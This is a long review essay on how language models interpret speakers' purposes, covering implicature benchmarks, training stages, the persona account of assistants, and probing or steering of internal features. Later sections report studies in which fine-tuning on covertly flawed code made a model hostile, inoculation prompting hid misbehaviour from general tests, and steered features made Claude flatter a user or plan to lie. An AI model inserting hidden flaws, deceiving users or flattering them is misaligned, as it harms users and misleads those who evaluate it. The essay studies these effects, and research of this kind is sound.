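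The telephone conversations are at the other extreme, with every model except Llama 3.3 70B scoring below chance. This may be partly because the researchers scored people and models differently. In one conversation, a speaker says, "We're close to the golf course", and the implied belief is that the family plays golf near home. A model had to favour "True" over "False", but a cautious reading might not support "True", since plenty of people live near golf courses and never play. People rated the belief from 1 to 7, and the researchers counted them as recognising it if their ratings were, on balance, above their own averages. Half the items that each person rated included a cancellation, which lowered those averages, so a person could pass with a fairly moderate rating.

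Qwen 3 32B with reasoning turned on was the best model at recognising both the implicature and its cancellation. It recognised both in 76% of the two-line conversations and 40% of the telephone ones, compared with 90% and 72% for people. In the telephone conversations, GPT-5.4 kept its original answer after 96% of irrelevant follow-ups. But it adjusted correctly to only 32% each of the cancelling remarks and the remarks that should have strengthened the belief.

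I doubt that GPT-5.4 fails to update as often as this result suggests. OpenAI's models do not expose the necessary probabilities, so the researchers estimated them by asking each question ten times. If a model answered "True" all ten times, the estimate could not rise, and if it answered "False" all ten times, the estimate could not fall. Both would count as failures to update. Asking models to rate the belief from 1 to 7, as people did, would have made the comparison fairer.

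### Replies without words

Listeners also use what they see and hear. MIT News describes a study of 800 people in which Sammy Floyd, Olessia Jouravlev and colleagues found that people's skills at working out implied meanings fall into three clusters, based on social conventions, knowledge of the physical world and tone of voice. Written tests leave out most of the third cluster. *Read the Room, Read the Image* (2026) tests indirect requests in English and Korean, with the clues to their meaning in a picture.

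*Unveiling the Limits of Large Language Models in Inferring Pragmatic Meaning* (Eo and Lim, 2026) tests models on text dialogues in which one person replies without words. In one example, someone asks for help with moving house at the weekend, and the reply is only "...". Other replies are an emoji or a gesture described in brackets, such as pointing at a broken laptop after being told to write ten pages a day. The models are told to assume that both people are taking the conversation seriously, and must then choose the best of five interpretations.

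Most models did nearly as well as people on indirect spoken replies, such as "Oh, my legs hurt". When the reply had no words, o3's score fell from 96% to 73%, GPT-4o's from 82% to 46% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 94% to 54%. The scores of six students fell only from 99% to 91%. Of the wordless replies, silence was hardest for the models, at 45% on average, and gestures were easiest, at 67%.

Vague descriptions made up more than half of the errors by the three models that Eo and Lim examined. One example is that one person is asking a question and the other is not responding. That description is true, so a model that chooses it may have failed to recognize the silence as a refusal, or it may tend to choose statements that could not be wrong. Worked examples in the prompt helped the larger models, especially o3, which suggests that part of the difficulty was working out what kind of answer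 the researchers wanted. These models are from 2025 or earlier, and I expect the best current ones to do considerably better.

### Asking a model and reading its probabilities

Most of these tests ask the model a question about what someone said. Researchers can instead measure the probabilities the model assigns to different continuations of the words themselves. Hu and Levy (2023) compared the two methods in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* and found that models generally did worse when they were asked questions about language than when their probabilities were measured. A model that gives a wrong answer may therefore still have the relevant knowledge.

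Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried both methods on implicatures like the one from "some" to "not all". A standard account of this inference is the Rational Speech Act model, which *On the Same Wavelength?* also uses. It has two steps:

P_speaker(words | situation) ∝ P_literal(situation | words)

P_listener(situation | words) ∝ P_speaker(words | situation) × P(situation)

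A speaker prefers words that would lead a literal-minded listener to the right situation. The real listener then reasons backwards from the words to the situation.

Suppose Ann is equally likely to have eaten all of the cookies or only some of them. "She ate some" is literally true in both cases, so a literal listener who hears it gives each case a probability of 1/2. "She ate all" is true only if she ate them all, so a literal listener who hears it gives that case a probability of 1. Suppose also that the speaker chooses each sentence in proportion to the probability it would lead a literal listener to give the truth. If Ann ate them all, the speaker says "some" a third of the time. If she ate only some, the speaker always says "some". A listener who knows how the speaker chooses and hears "some" can then give a probability of 1/(1 + 1/3), or 3/4, to Ann having eaten only some of the cookies.

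In practice, the strength of the inference varies from word to word. People readily infer "not all" from "some" but are much less likely to infer "not hot" from "warm". Cho used 60 such pairs of words, each in 100 sentences, to see whether models would show the same variation. The direct method checked whether

P("The movie is not excellent" | "The movie is good") > P("The movie is excellent" | "The movie is good").

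The other method asked the model whether it could infer the sentence containing "not" from "The movie is good", or which of the two sentences it could infer.

Results from the two methods were only weakly correlated (−0.15 to 0.27). Unlike Hu and Levy, Cho usually got higher scores by asking the models. But some of the highest scores came from several Qwen2 models that, when they had to choose between the two sentences, chose the one with "not" almost every time, for every pair of words. A model that understood these words as people do would have chosen it less consistently for "warm".

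This may be because the sentence with "not" was always option 1, so a model biased toward answering "1" would get a perfect score. Hu and colleagues had guarded against such biases by shuffling their options.

The direct method also has problems. "The movie is not excellent" tends to be less probable because it is longer, whatever the model has inferred. And if "good" already implies "not excellent", a speaker has less reason to add the second statement. Merrill and colleagues faced the same difficulty with entailment. Cho tested only small, older models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. Tests of larger models would still have the problems of both methods.

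### Judging a remark and making one

Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, had 14 models both judge and produce language on the same items to see whether they were better at judging. A person has such a gap when they notice that a remark is tactless but can't think of a better one.

One task used German questions about politics that contained a false assumption, as "How old is the current king of France?" does. It tested whether a model rejected the assumption when answering, and whether it could tell if a given answer had accepted or rejected it. On one set of questions, Mistral 7B rejected only 2% of the false assumptions but judged over 30% of the answers correctly. The judging prompt spelled out the false assumption, but when answering, the model had to notice it unprompted, so the gap does not show that the model already knew the assumptions were false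 when it answered.

Another task compares the two roles more fairly because the model sees the same story in both. It either chooses between two words to fill a gap, such as "the" and "a", or judges whether a completed sentence is appropriate. For example, people say "the sun" because everyone knows there is only one, and "a sun" would sound odd. Many models were again better judges than speakers, with Qwen 3 14B better by 56 percentage points. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 filled every gap correctly and were 14 and 18 points worse as judges. Filling a gap is similar to the next-token prediction that models are trained on, so it is not surprising that a strong model can do it perfectly and still make mistakes when judging sentences.

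Most models were no more likely to fill a gap correctly when they had judged the same sentence correctly. In a third task, on logical deduction, the researchers' program could interpret only 5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's judgements because of their format, so the model's recorded accuracy of 5% reflects the format problem more than its logic.

Models can make more kinds of mistakes when they write whole scenes. Arai and Ren asked both GPT-4o and people to invent situations in which a question would carry a given meaning. To make "Are we having dinner at home tonight?" an insult, one person had a husband say it to his wife after a failed home-cooked meal. GPT-4o had an adult child say it mockingly to a parent after seeing a messy dining area. Raters more often considered GPT-4o's scenes the more original, but they found the people's scenes better at conveying the intended meaning.

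The clue-giving game measures production most directly, because a clue is good only if somebody guesses the right number from it. When Qwen 3 32B simply wrote a clue, people's guesses were off by 15.5 points on average, compared with 9.0 for clues written by other people. It did better when the researchers had it propose 32 clues and favoured those from which a simulated listener, also Qwen, would guess the number. For 60 on the scale from short to long, its original clue was "Jeans", and people guessed 84. With the second method its clue was "Novella", and they guessed 49.

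Across all the numbers, the best version of this method reduced people's average error to 11.6. When Qwen was the listener, the error was 6.8, lower than the 9.9 for human clues. If the researchers had relied on Qwen to judge the clues, they would have concluded that the model gave better clues than people.

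## What each stage of training adds

Most of the models in these tests were finished assistants, so their scores do not show which stage of training taught them to interpret people. Early evidence pointed to post-training. Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, used 600 short exchanges in which somebody answers a yes-or-no question indirectly. In one, Esther asks Juan whether he can come to her party on Friday, and he replies, "I have to work." The researchers gave each model two copies of the exchange, one ending "which means no" and the other "which means yes". For most models, they counted an answer as correct if the right copy had the higher probability. People averaged 86%. (The collection they drew on has 718 such exchanges, as PILAPS does, so the two tests probably share their material. If so, Gemini 3.5 Flash's 86% in English was about average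 for a person.)

Base models scored between 51% and 61%, where guessing would score 50%. Fine-tuning on dialogue, or on standard benchmarks with one instruction per benchmark, hardly helped. But OpenAI's assistants scored between 71% and 82%. Ruis and colleagues attributed the higher scores to fine-tuning on varied examples that each have their own instruction. They concluded that pretraining alone had not yet produced this kind of understanding, though it might in much larger models.

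OpenAI had not published how it trained its assistants, so other differences could explain the gap. The cleanest comparison is between two versions of a Cohere model that, according to Ruis and colleagues, differ only in this kind of fine-tuning. The base version scored 59% and the tuned version 60%. With five solved examples in the prompt, the scores were 65% and 75%.

The examples probably just showed the tuned model what kind of answer to give, rather than teaching it about implicature, because it did just as well when the researchers gave the examples random answers. The test therefore partly measured whether a model could tell that it was supposed to choose between "yes" and "no", and fine-tuning can help with that without teaching a model anything about people. This may not explain the whole gap, since the base version was still 10 points behind when given the same five examples.

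### Why a speaker chose one reply over another

In *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested 22 open models whose training is better documented. Eighteen of these were versions of six models, each tested at three stages: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, and the model after direct preference optimisation (DPO). The other four were base models from the Qwen 3 family.

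Their test, ALTPRAG, asks for an explanation. In one item, two colleagues are leaving work on a Friday, and one asks, "Are you going to the gym?" There are two possible replies:

- "Yes, I've been slacking off lately and need to catch up."
- "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?"

Both replies mean yes. The model has to explain what the speaker is trying to do with one reply and why someone might prefer it to the other. According to the reference answers, the reply about slacking off is sincere and open, while the question about Fridays is a joke that could bring colleagues closer if they both like banter.

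GPT-4.1 scored each explanation from 1 to 10 by how well it matched the reference. Base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged about 6, and models after DPO generally scored 8 or more. GPT-4.1 also compared explanations by different versions of the same model and chose the better one. The table shows how often the later version won.

| Model | Supervised fine-tuning beat base | DPO beat supervised fine-tuning |
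|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 73% | 80% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 72% | 77% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 43% | 92% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 68% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61% | 90% |

The version after DPO also beat the base version between 80% and 90% of the time for every model.

Yu and colleagues write that the same order held across model families and sizes, but OLMo 2 32B is an exception. Its base version beat the fine-tuned version 57% of the time, and the fine-tuned version then lost to the DPO version by a very large margin. Both stages probably changed mainly how the model wrote its explanations, since it would be strange for supervised fine-tuning to damage the model's understanding of people and for DPO to then more than repair it.

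### Understanding a reply and explaining it well

The design of ALTPRAG makes this a serious possibility for the other models too. GPT-4o wrote the replies and the reference explanations. Three of the researchers then checked them, and only 650 of the 1,298 items passed. This should have removed most of the mistakes, but the remaining references are still the kind of explanation an assistant would write, and another assistant judged how well each answer matched them. A post-trained model has learned to write like an assistant, which gives it an advantage whether or not it understands speakers any better.

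In one item, a nervous man on his first skydive tells his instructor that he packed the parachute himself and is sure it won't open. The instructor replies that they have double-checked it and he is in safe hands. The fine-tuned and DPO versions of a Llama model both identified the reply as reassurance and explained that reassurance matters when people do something dangerous. The DPO version's answer was about 70% longer, adding that the reply sounds professional and that a joke might seem flippant. GPT-4.1 preferred the DPO version, partly because the reference also mentioned a professional tone.

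Some of the differences are real failures of understanding. In another item, Callie arrives two hours late to a dinner party, and the host sarcastically says how glad he is that she could fit them into her busy schedule. She replies, "Well, it's a good thing I'm fashionably late, right?" The base version of OLMo 2 7B explained this joke as an expression of gratitude, apparently because it had confused Callie with the host. That explanation still scored 5 out of 10, so an average of 6 is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems.

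Yu and colleagues also had people rate a sample of the explanations. These ratings correlated with GPT-4.1's scores at 0.65 to 0.85, so GPT-4.1 was not scoring at random. But people, like GPT-4.1, may prefer a fuller explanation to a short one that gets the purpose right.

Two other choices helped the base models. Yu and colleagues describe the test as having no examples in the prompt, but the prompt included an assistant's sample answers to other questions. They also excluded from the averages any answers that GPT-4.1 labeled as nonsense, which base models produce more often. The scores therefore measure how well a base model can explain a reply after seeing how an assistant answers questions, counting only its coherent answers.

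A smaller experiment in the same paper gives better evidence about base models. Yu and colleagues took the yes-or-no test of Ruis and colleagues, which needs no judge or written explanation, and repeated it on newer base models. The OLMo 2 models scored between 71% and 76%, and a Qwen 3 model with only 4 billion parameters scored 70%. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, had scored 58%. The newer base models did about as well as most of OpenAI's early assistants, so the conclusion that pretraining was not enough no longer holds.

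It is less clear that human text was enough. The exchanges had been public since 2020, so some of the newer models may have been trained on them. Like the recent base models in the style comparisons, these models may also have learned from text written by assistants.

The amount of training text also seems to matter. The base Qwen 3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens, averaged 6.5 on ALTPRAG. OLMo 2 7B is about four times as large but was trained on only 4 trillion tokens, and it averaged 6.1. The training texts also differed in content, so we cannot tell how much of the difference in scores comes from the quantity of text and how much from its quality.

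Good base models can therefore work out many indirect answers, and post-training makes models much better at explaining what a speaker is doing. Researchers don't yet know how much it improves the understanding behind those explanations. One way to find out would be to give every version of these models a multiple-choice test with equally well-written options. This would only measure whether a model recognises a speaker's purpose, so preference optimisation might change what the model does in a conversation, such as whether it asks a clarifying question, without changing its score.

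### Practice in imagining what else someone could have said

If models already know more than they use, training might improve their interpretations without giving them new information about people. Park, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAGREST*, tried this with a method that has four steps:

1. The model writes short scenes, each with a question about what somebody meant and an answer. It rates them, and the researchers discard the lower-rated half.
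2. The model answers its own questions with the help of a prompt that tells it to compare what the speaker said with what she would probably have said if she had meant something else. For example, if she had meant that Ann ate all the cookies, she would have said "all".
3. The researchers keep the answers that the model itself judges correct and fine-tune it on them without the special prompt, so that it learns to make the comparison unprompted.
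4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for new answers that it judges correct.

The table gives the results for Qwen 3 14B, an assistant that had already been through ordinary post-training. The table also includes a control that went through the same steps, but with a prompt that asked it to think about the speaker's meaning and did not mention alternatives. The last column covers cases where a word stands for something associated with it, as when a waiter calls a customer "the ham sandwich".

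| | Seven phenomena (Hu and colleagues) | Indirect answers (Ruis and colleagues) | Words for associated things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.7% | 82.7% | 71.8% |
| Control | 84.6% | 84.3% | 76.2% |
| Full method | 85.8% | 86.5% | 80.3% |
| People | 86.4% | 86.2% | 80.0% |

The full method raised Qwen 3 14B's average by 5.5 points, which brought it to about the human average on all three tests. The smaller Qwen 3 8B gained 5.4 points. But the control also gained 3.0 points, so more than half of the improvement came from practice with self-made problems rather than from thinking about alternatives. The standard errors are between about 1 and 3 points per score, so the 2.5-point difference between the full method and the control is uncertain. Park and colleagues repeated the full method three times with similar results, but they do not report repeated runs of the control.

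The pattern of errors adds some support for their explanation. On the test by Hu and colleagues, mistakes in which a model missed what the speaker was trying to do fell from 40 to 22, and literal readings fell from 30 to 15. Thinking about alternatives ought to prevent both kinds of mistake. Mistakes in which a model inferred something without enough support did not fall. Someone who imagines what else a speaker could have said still has to decide which possibilities fit the situation.

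The model wrote the questions and answers and did the judging, so it learned few new facts about people from this training and mostly learned to apply what it already knew. The researchers supplied some theory, though, including the list of phenomena and the prompt about alternatives. Because they started with models already trained as assistants, the experiment cannot show whether the knowledge came from pretraining or from earlier post-training.

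The content of post-training matters more than the name of the stage. After Park and colleagues trained two Qwen models with a form of DPO on human-labelled questions about social situations, the models' scores on the test by Hu and colleagues fell by 6 and 4 points.

### The assistant as a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic, Claude's developer, describe the stages more generally in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). They start from Andreas's argument that a model predicts text better if it can infer what the writer wants. In their account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. A user who talks to Claude is mainly dealing with this character.

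One of their examples is a story that a base version of Claude completed. Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. This is a subtle use of language because it does harm while appearing to help. If a base model can already write a character who would do this, post-training does not need to teach it how to use language this way. Post-training mainly has to determine which character's purposes the model's answers will serve.

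The account also makes predictions about training. It treats each training example as evidence about what the Assistant is like. If *x* is a prompt and *y* is the answer that the model learns to give, the idea is roughly that

P(character | *x*, *y*) ∝ P(character) × P(*y* | *x*, character).

Training on an answer should therefore make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that prompt. The prompt matters because it can change what an answer reveals about the person giving it.

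### The same code, asked for and not asked for

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026, *Nature*) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which a user asks for ordinary help and the assistant replies with code that contains an undisclosed security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to misbehave in conversations unrelated to code. When a user said she had had enough of her husband, it suggested having him killed. On a set of selected questions, 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile, compared with none of the original model's.

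Betley and colleagues then trained another model on the same insecure code, but changed the user's messages so that the user asked for insecure code, for example to teach a security class. This model did not develop similar misbehaviour. They suggest that the assistant's apparent intent matters, not just the content of its messages.

Some invented numbers show how the formula explains this. Suppose that before training there is a 1% chance that the Assistant is malicious. A malicious programmer slips in a flaw half the time when nobody asks for one, and a helpful programmer does so one time in a thousand. A single flawed answer then raises the chance of malice to

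(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 83%.

If a teacher asks for flawed code, both programmers might provide it nine times out of ten, so the chance of malice stays at 1%.

In Austin's terms, providing flawed code that the teacher asked for grants a request, while hiding a flaw that nobody wanted is closer to a betrayal. The code is the same in both cases, but its purpose differs, and so does the way the model generalises from it. This is some of the best evidence that models are sensitive to what a text is for, because it does not depend on asking a model what anybody meant.

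The numbers should not be taken too literally. If training worked like this formula, a few examples would make malice almost certain, yet after 6,000 the model gave acceptable answers to most of the questions. The account also explains the result better than it would have predicted it. Many programmers write insecure code because they are careless or badly taught, so it would have seemed natural too for the model to become merely incompetent. One possible reply is that the flaws in these examples often look too gratuitous to be accidents.

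A model like GPT-4o will often write insecure code when a teacher asks for it, so training on such answers has little to change. The model trained on the harmless version might therefore have stayed well behaved because it learned less, rather than because the requests had an innocent purpose.

Developers now use this effect deliberately. In inoculation prompting, they add a prompt during training that asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model is less likely to show it later. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained on insecure code with a prompt calling the assistant malicious and evil behaved well by default. They behaved badly when told "You are evil", which fits the persona account. They also misbehaved to some degree when told "You write insecure code" or even "You write secure code". The last prompt gives the Assistant a good purpose, so the models were probably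 responding to the mention of code.

*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation prompting hides misbehaviour from general tests but leaves it in place for prompts that resemble the training context. Models therefore pick up superficial features of the training examples as well as purpose, and these features can trigger the wrong character.

Betley and colleagues found the effect in a base model too. After training on insecure code, the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B answered every question with code, so the researchers placed their questions inside a web application. In that setting, it gave misaligned answers more often than the post-trained version did. This suggests that the link between sabotage and other bad behaviour was already present after pretraining, as the persona account would predict. But it is hard to say how strong the effect was,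 because some answers could count as either insecure code or misbehaviour.

### Purposes that may not belong to any character

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. At one extreme, a model is a neutral simulator, and any goals in its output belong to the characters it simulates. At the other, the model has its own goals and plays the Assistant only when this serves them. They also suggest an intermediate possibility, in which post-training creates a simple mechanism for switching between characters.

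Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate a well-informed character who lies, or it could switch, whenever the Olympics come up, to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 and who honestly doesn't know. In the second case, no character intends to deceive users, so studying the characters' intentions would not reveal that the system as a whole still misleads them.

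One of their own experiments also fits poorly with the simplest version of the account. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user offers it one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. Heads means a problem about dice, and tails means working out how to poison a city's water supply. The message breaks off just before the result, so the model has to continue the user's words, not the Assistant's. It gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Across many versions of this test, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probabilities.

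Post-training had evidently changed what the model predicted would happen, as well as how the Assistant behaved. Perhaps the Assistant's preferences affect everything the model writes, or perhaps the model itself has acquired them. Marks and colleagues do not think the result shows which explanation is right.

Many of a model's internal representations seem to survive post-training. *Whether, Not Which* (2026), for instance, reports that probes could read emotion from base models as accurately as from their instruction-tuned versions. But post-training may teach some abilities from scratch. Marks and colleagues also cite a study in which small models appeared to learn during fine-tuning to solve difficult chess puzzles that they couldn't solve before.

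Some critics expect heavy reinforcement learning to distort the Assistant until it no longer resembles anybody in the training text. Training that rewards finished tasks might loosen the character's idea of honesty to allow convenient falsehoods. It might also turn useful steps, such as gathering information or flattering people, into goals that the Assistant pursues even when they no longer help with the task. Marks and colleagues agree that more post-training gives such goals more opportunity to develop. Their impression is that the account did not become noticeably less useful to them during 2025, when developers greatly increased post-training, but they did not measure this.

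If the critics are right, a model might still learn from human text how people persuade and bargain, but get its own goals from whatever its developers rewarded, such as a better price in a negotiation.

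## Looking inside models for representations of purpose

A model's answer often does not show whether the model inferred what a speaker wants or relied on a cue such as a matching word. Researchers therefore also study activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer for each token.

### Reading activations and changing them

To train a probe, researchers collect texts whose purpose they already know, run the model on them and record its activations at a chosen layer and token. They then fit a simple classifier to the recordings, leaving the model itself unchanged, and test the classifier on new texts. For a yes-or-no property, the usual probe calculates

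P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)), where *s* = *w*·*h* + *b*.

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* has a weight for each of them, and *b* is a constant. *w*·*h* is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight.

Suppose a model has only two activations, and a probe estimates whether "The shop closes at six" is a request to leave. The probe's weights are 2 and −1, and *b* = 0. If the sentence is said at 5:55 and the activations are 1.5 and 0.5, then *s* is 2.5 and the estimated probability of a request is 92%. If it is said at noon and the activations are 0.2 and 1.4, then *s* is −1 and the probability is 27%.

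The probe may be detecting something that tends to accompany the purpose, rather than the purpose itself. For example, if all the requests in its training texts happen in the evening, it may have learned to detect evenings. Researchers can guard against this by testing the probe on unfamiliar wordings and comparing it with a classifier that only counts words. But even a probe that detects the purpose itself does not show that the model uses this information.

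To find out whether activations affect the output, researchers change them while the model is running and see what it writes. One method, called steering, replaces *h* with *h* + α*v*, where *v* is a direction associated with the property and α sets the strength. Another, called patching, replaces activations with ones copied from a run on a different text. In the example, adding 1 and −0.5 to the noon activations raises the probe's probability to 82%. That increase follows from the probe's formula, so researchers would still need to check whether the model now continues the story with the customer heading for the door.

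Researchers can test whether activations associated with a purpose can affect what a model writes by adding them and seeing whether the text changes. Even if it does, the model may not rely on these activations in ordinary use, because a large enough change can have effects that never occur otherwise. Two useful checks are to make equally large changes in random directions and to remove an activation that was already there.

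### A unit for praise and complaint

In an early intervention study, *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network with 4,096 units only on product reviews. The network learned to predict the next byte, roughly the next character, of 82 million Amazon reviews. They then used its activations to classify other reviews as positive or negative. A cut-off on the value of a single unit classified 92.3% of film reviews correctly, compared with 92.9% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.

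They also fixed the unit's value while the network generated reviews. At the positive setting, it generated lines like "Best hammock ever!" At the negative setting, it generated complaints about broken products and wasted money, though some of these reviews also contained praise. Changing the unit's value affected the reviews' sentiment, which shows that learning to predict text can be enough for a network to develop a unit that both tracks an attitude and controls its expression.

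However, reviews that express the same attitude can serve different goals. A customer who criticises a hammock may want to warn other buyers or to get a refund. The seller may post a glowing review to sell more hammocks. The unit tracks whether a review sounds pleased, so it would not distinguish the seller from a happy customer.

### How one sentence supports another

Rhetorical relations are closer to purpose, because some of them describe what a passage is meant to do for the reader. In *Examining the rhetorical capacities of neural language models*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2020) ran a parser on 40,833 film reviews to identify these relations. They trained probes on six models, each with 12 layers, to predict 24 features of the parser's output. Eighteen features were counts of relations such as contrast and explanation, and the other six described the length of the basic units of text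 and the shape of the tree that connects them.

Models in the BERT family did best and GPT-2 did worst. Zhu and colleagues suggest this is because BERT uses the words on both sides of a token, while GPT-2 uses only the earlier ones. But GPT-2's activations, averaged over its layers, did worse than a baseline that gave each word a fixed list of random numbers. GPT-2 certainly has information about which words are in the text, so this small probe may have had trouble reading its activations. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the information being probed for.

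The random numbers also did almost as well as standard word representations, with an average error of 0.724 compared with 0.699 for the better of two sets. The probes may have relied heavily on a review's vocabulary and length, since long reviews have more relations of most kinds. The parser was not very reliable. Parsers of this type label slightly more than 60% of relations correctly, and people only about 66%. Evidence and Motivation, two of the relations that most clearly describe an effect on the reader, had no categories of their own.

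Miao and Kan (2025), in *Discursive Circuits*, went further by intervening. They fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 to choose between two endings. After "Bob is hungry, so", the right ending is "he goes to the canteen", and after "Bob is hungry, but", it is "the canteen is closed". They then ran the model on the "but" version while patching in activations from the "so" version, one connection between the model's components at a time, to find the connections that mattered most. They measured success as

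(preference for the "so" ending after patching) / (the full model's preference for it when it reads "so").

Patching about 200 connections brought this to around 90%. Patching the same number of randomly chosen connections had almost no effect. The model therefore uses these 200 or so connections to choose an ending that fits the relation.

The connections Miao and Kan found with one theory of discourse also worked on examples from two others, including RST. This is not very surprising, because they had matched the relations in all three theories to a common set of connecting words, and GPT-4o-mini had written all the alternative endings. A model could also do this task by learning how "so" and "but" constrain what comes next, without representing why the writer is telling us about Bob.

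### What persuasion probes detect

In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained three kinds of probe on conversations in which one person tries to persuade another. The first predicts whether the attempt succeeds. The second estimates the listener's personality on five standard traits, including agreeableness and neuroticism. The third classifies the persuader's appeals as logical, emotional or based on credibility.

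For training, they had GPT-4o write about 100 dialogues for each category. In one, a teacher asks a principal to adopt a new teaching method. The instructions had the principal start out sceptical and accept on the fourth reply. Because the outcome was fixed before the teacher made any argument, the probe could learn to recognise when someone gives in, but not which arguments persuade people.

The probes read the activations of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, as it processed the finished conversations. Jaipersaud and colleagues tested them on DailyPersuasion, a collection of dialogues between GPT-based agents, and PersuasionForGood, a collection of conversations in which one person asks another to donate part of their pay for the study to the charity Save the Children.

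On DailyPersuasion, the success probe correctly classified 95% of whole conversations and 91% of individual replies by the listener. The 95% is weak evidence that the probe works, because most of these conversations ended in success and always predicting success would also have scored highly. A better measure is the probability that the probe scores a random successful conversation higher than a random failed one, which is 50% for guessing. On a balanced sample, this probability reached 100% at the second-to-last turn.

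In the dialogues between agents, the probe did poorly until the last turn or two, when the listener usually decided. In the human conversations, it did best around turns 8 to 12 of about 20, when people typically said whether they would donate, and got worse after that. For example, when one man refused with "I just can't see doing that", the probe's estimate of the chance of success fell sharply, but it rose again when the two said a friendly goodbye.

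The simplest explanation is that the probe detects agreement. Deleting "no" or "not" from a reply strongly changed the probe's output, and the probe predicted the outcome poorly before the listener had announced a decision. In Austin's terms, it detects signs of the effect but reveals little about how the persuader tried to produce it.

The personality probes came closer than asking Llama directly to people's own questionnaire answers on extraversion, but did worse on conscientiousness and agreeableness. Their estimates also changed a lot within a conversation. One listener's estimated agreeableness dropped when she asked for more information, and her estimated neuroticism fell to the minimum when she agreed to donate. Personality doesn't change that fast, so the probes were probably responding to how people were talking at the time. This possibility weakens the finding that low agreeableness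 and high neuroticism early in a conversation predict failure, since someone who is already refusing will sound less agreeable.

There were no reliable labels for the type of appeal. GPT-4 and a human annotator agreed only modestly, with a score of 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Jaipersaud and colleagues write that one conversation has no clear credibility appeals before turn 10, yet in turn 9 the persuader mentions that IKEA and Disney are partners of the charity. Because they lacked reliable labels, they compared the probe's average mix of appeals at each turn with that of another model, GPT-4.1 Nano. The probe's mix was closer to GPT-4.1 Nano's than Llama's was when Llama was asked directly, and credibility was the most common appeal for both the probe and GPT-4.1 Nano. But two classifiers can agree on the average mix while disagreeing about most individual sentences.

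GPT-4.1 wrote some of the failed conversations in both test collections because there were too few real ones. The probe had not been trained to tell human from machine writing, so it could not simply use authorship as a cue. But failures generated on request are likely to be more obvious than real ones.

Despite the paper's title, the experiment reveals little about how language models persuade. Llama only processed existing conversations, and the original persuaders in PersuasionForGood were people. The researchers also didn't change any activations to test their effect. A closer test would probe a model while it was trying to persuade somebody, then change what the probe had found and check whether the model's arguments changed. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) uses interventions, but it studies models being persuaded. It finds that persuasive text affects a model's answers through a few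 attention heads, components that move information between tokens.

### Flattery, secrecy and sarcasm

A probe finds only what its designers chose to look for. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, searched more broadly, using a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. This is a small network that learns to rebuild the model's activations as

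*h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Each *d* is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each *f* measures how active that feature is on the current token. Training penalises both inaccurate rebuilding and too much activity. The largest version had 34 million features, but on average fewer than 300 were active at once. Researchers read the texts that activate a feature most, then give it a name.

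One feature was most active on lavish praise, such as film dialogue in which a servant tells his master that the master's wisdom is beyond question. Templeton and colleagues fixed it at five times its highest normal value and gave Claude a message from a user who claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses". Claude normally replied that the saying was old, but with the feature turned up it called the user's invention brilliant. Turning up a feature for secrecy made Claude plan, in its written reasoning, to lie to the user. Marks and colleagues cite a sarcasm feature that worked in the same way. These features are active on text in which people flatter, keep secrets or mock each other, so the experiments are causal evidence that the assistant can draw on representations of what people do with words.

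The settings were far outside the normal range, though, so the experiments show what the features can do, not how often they cause flattery or lies in ordinary conversations. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. A smaller experiment gives better evidence of normal use. They gave Claude a sentence in which John says he wants to be alone right now, followed by "John feels". Features for wanting to be alone and for sadness were active without any intervention, and setting either to zero made "sad" less likely relative to "happy", so the model was using them to infer John's state of mind from his words.

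Flattery and secrecy are closer to goals than sarcasm and sadness, which are mostly attitudes. People flatter to be liked and keep secrets to stop others from finding out. But a feature could make a model produce flattery without any aim of being liked. One way to check would be to have the user object to the praise. Someone who flattered to please would stop or become subtler, while a model that had only picked up the style might keep praising the user just as heavily.

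Other work finds similar directions for whole traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that researchers can automatically extract a "persona vector" from a description of a trait, and that steering at different strengths produces anything from mild agreeableness to absurd flattery. Marks and colleagues also describe work by Wang and others on versions of GPT-4o that began to misbehave generally after narrow training, as Betley and colleagues' model did. A "toxic persona" feature became more active in these versions. Turning it up increased the misbehaviour, while turning it down reduced it. The same feature was active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text.

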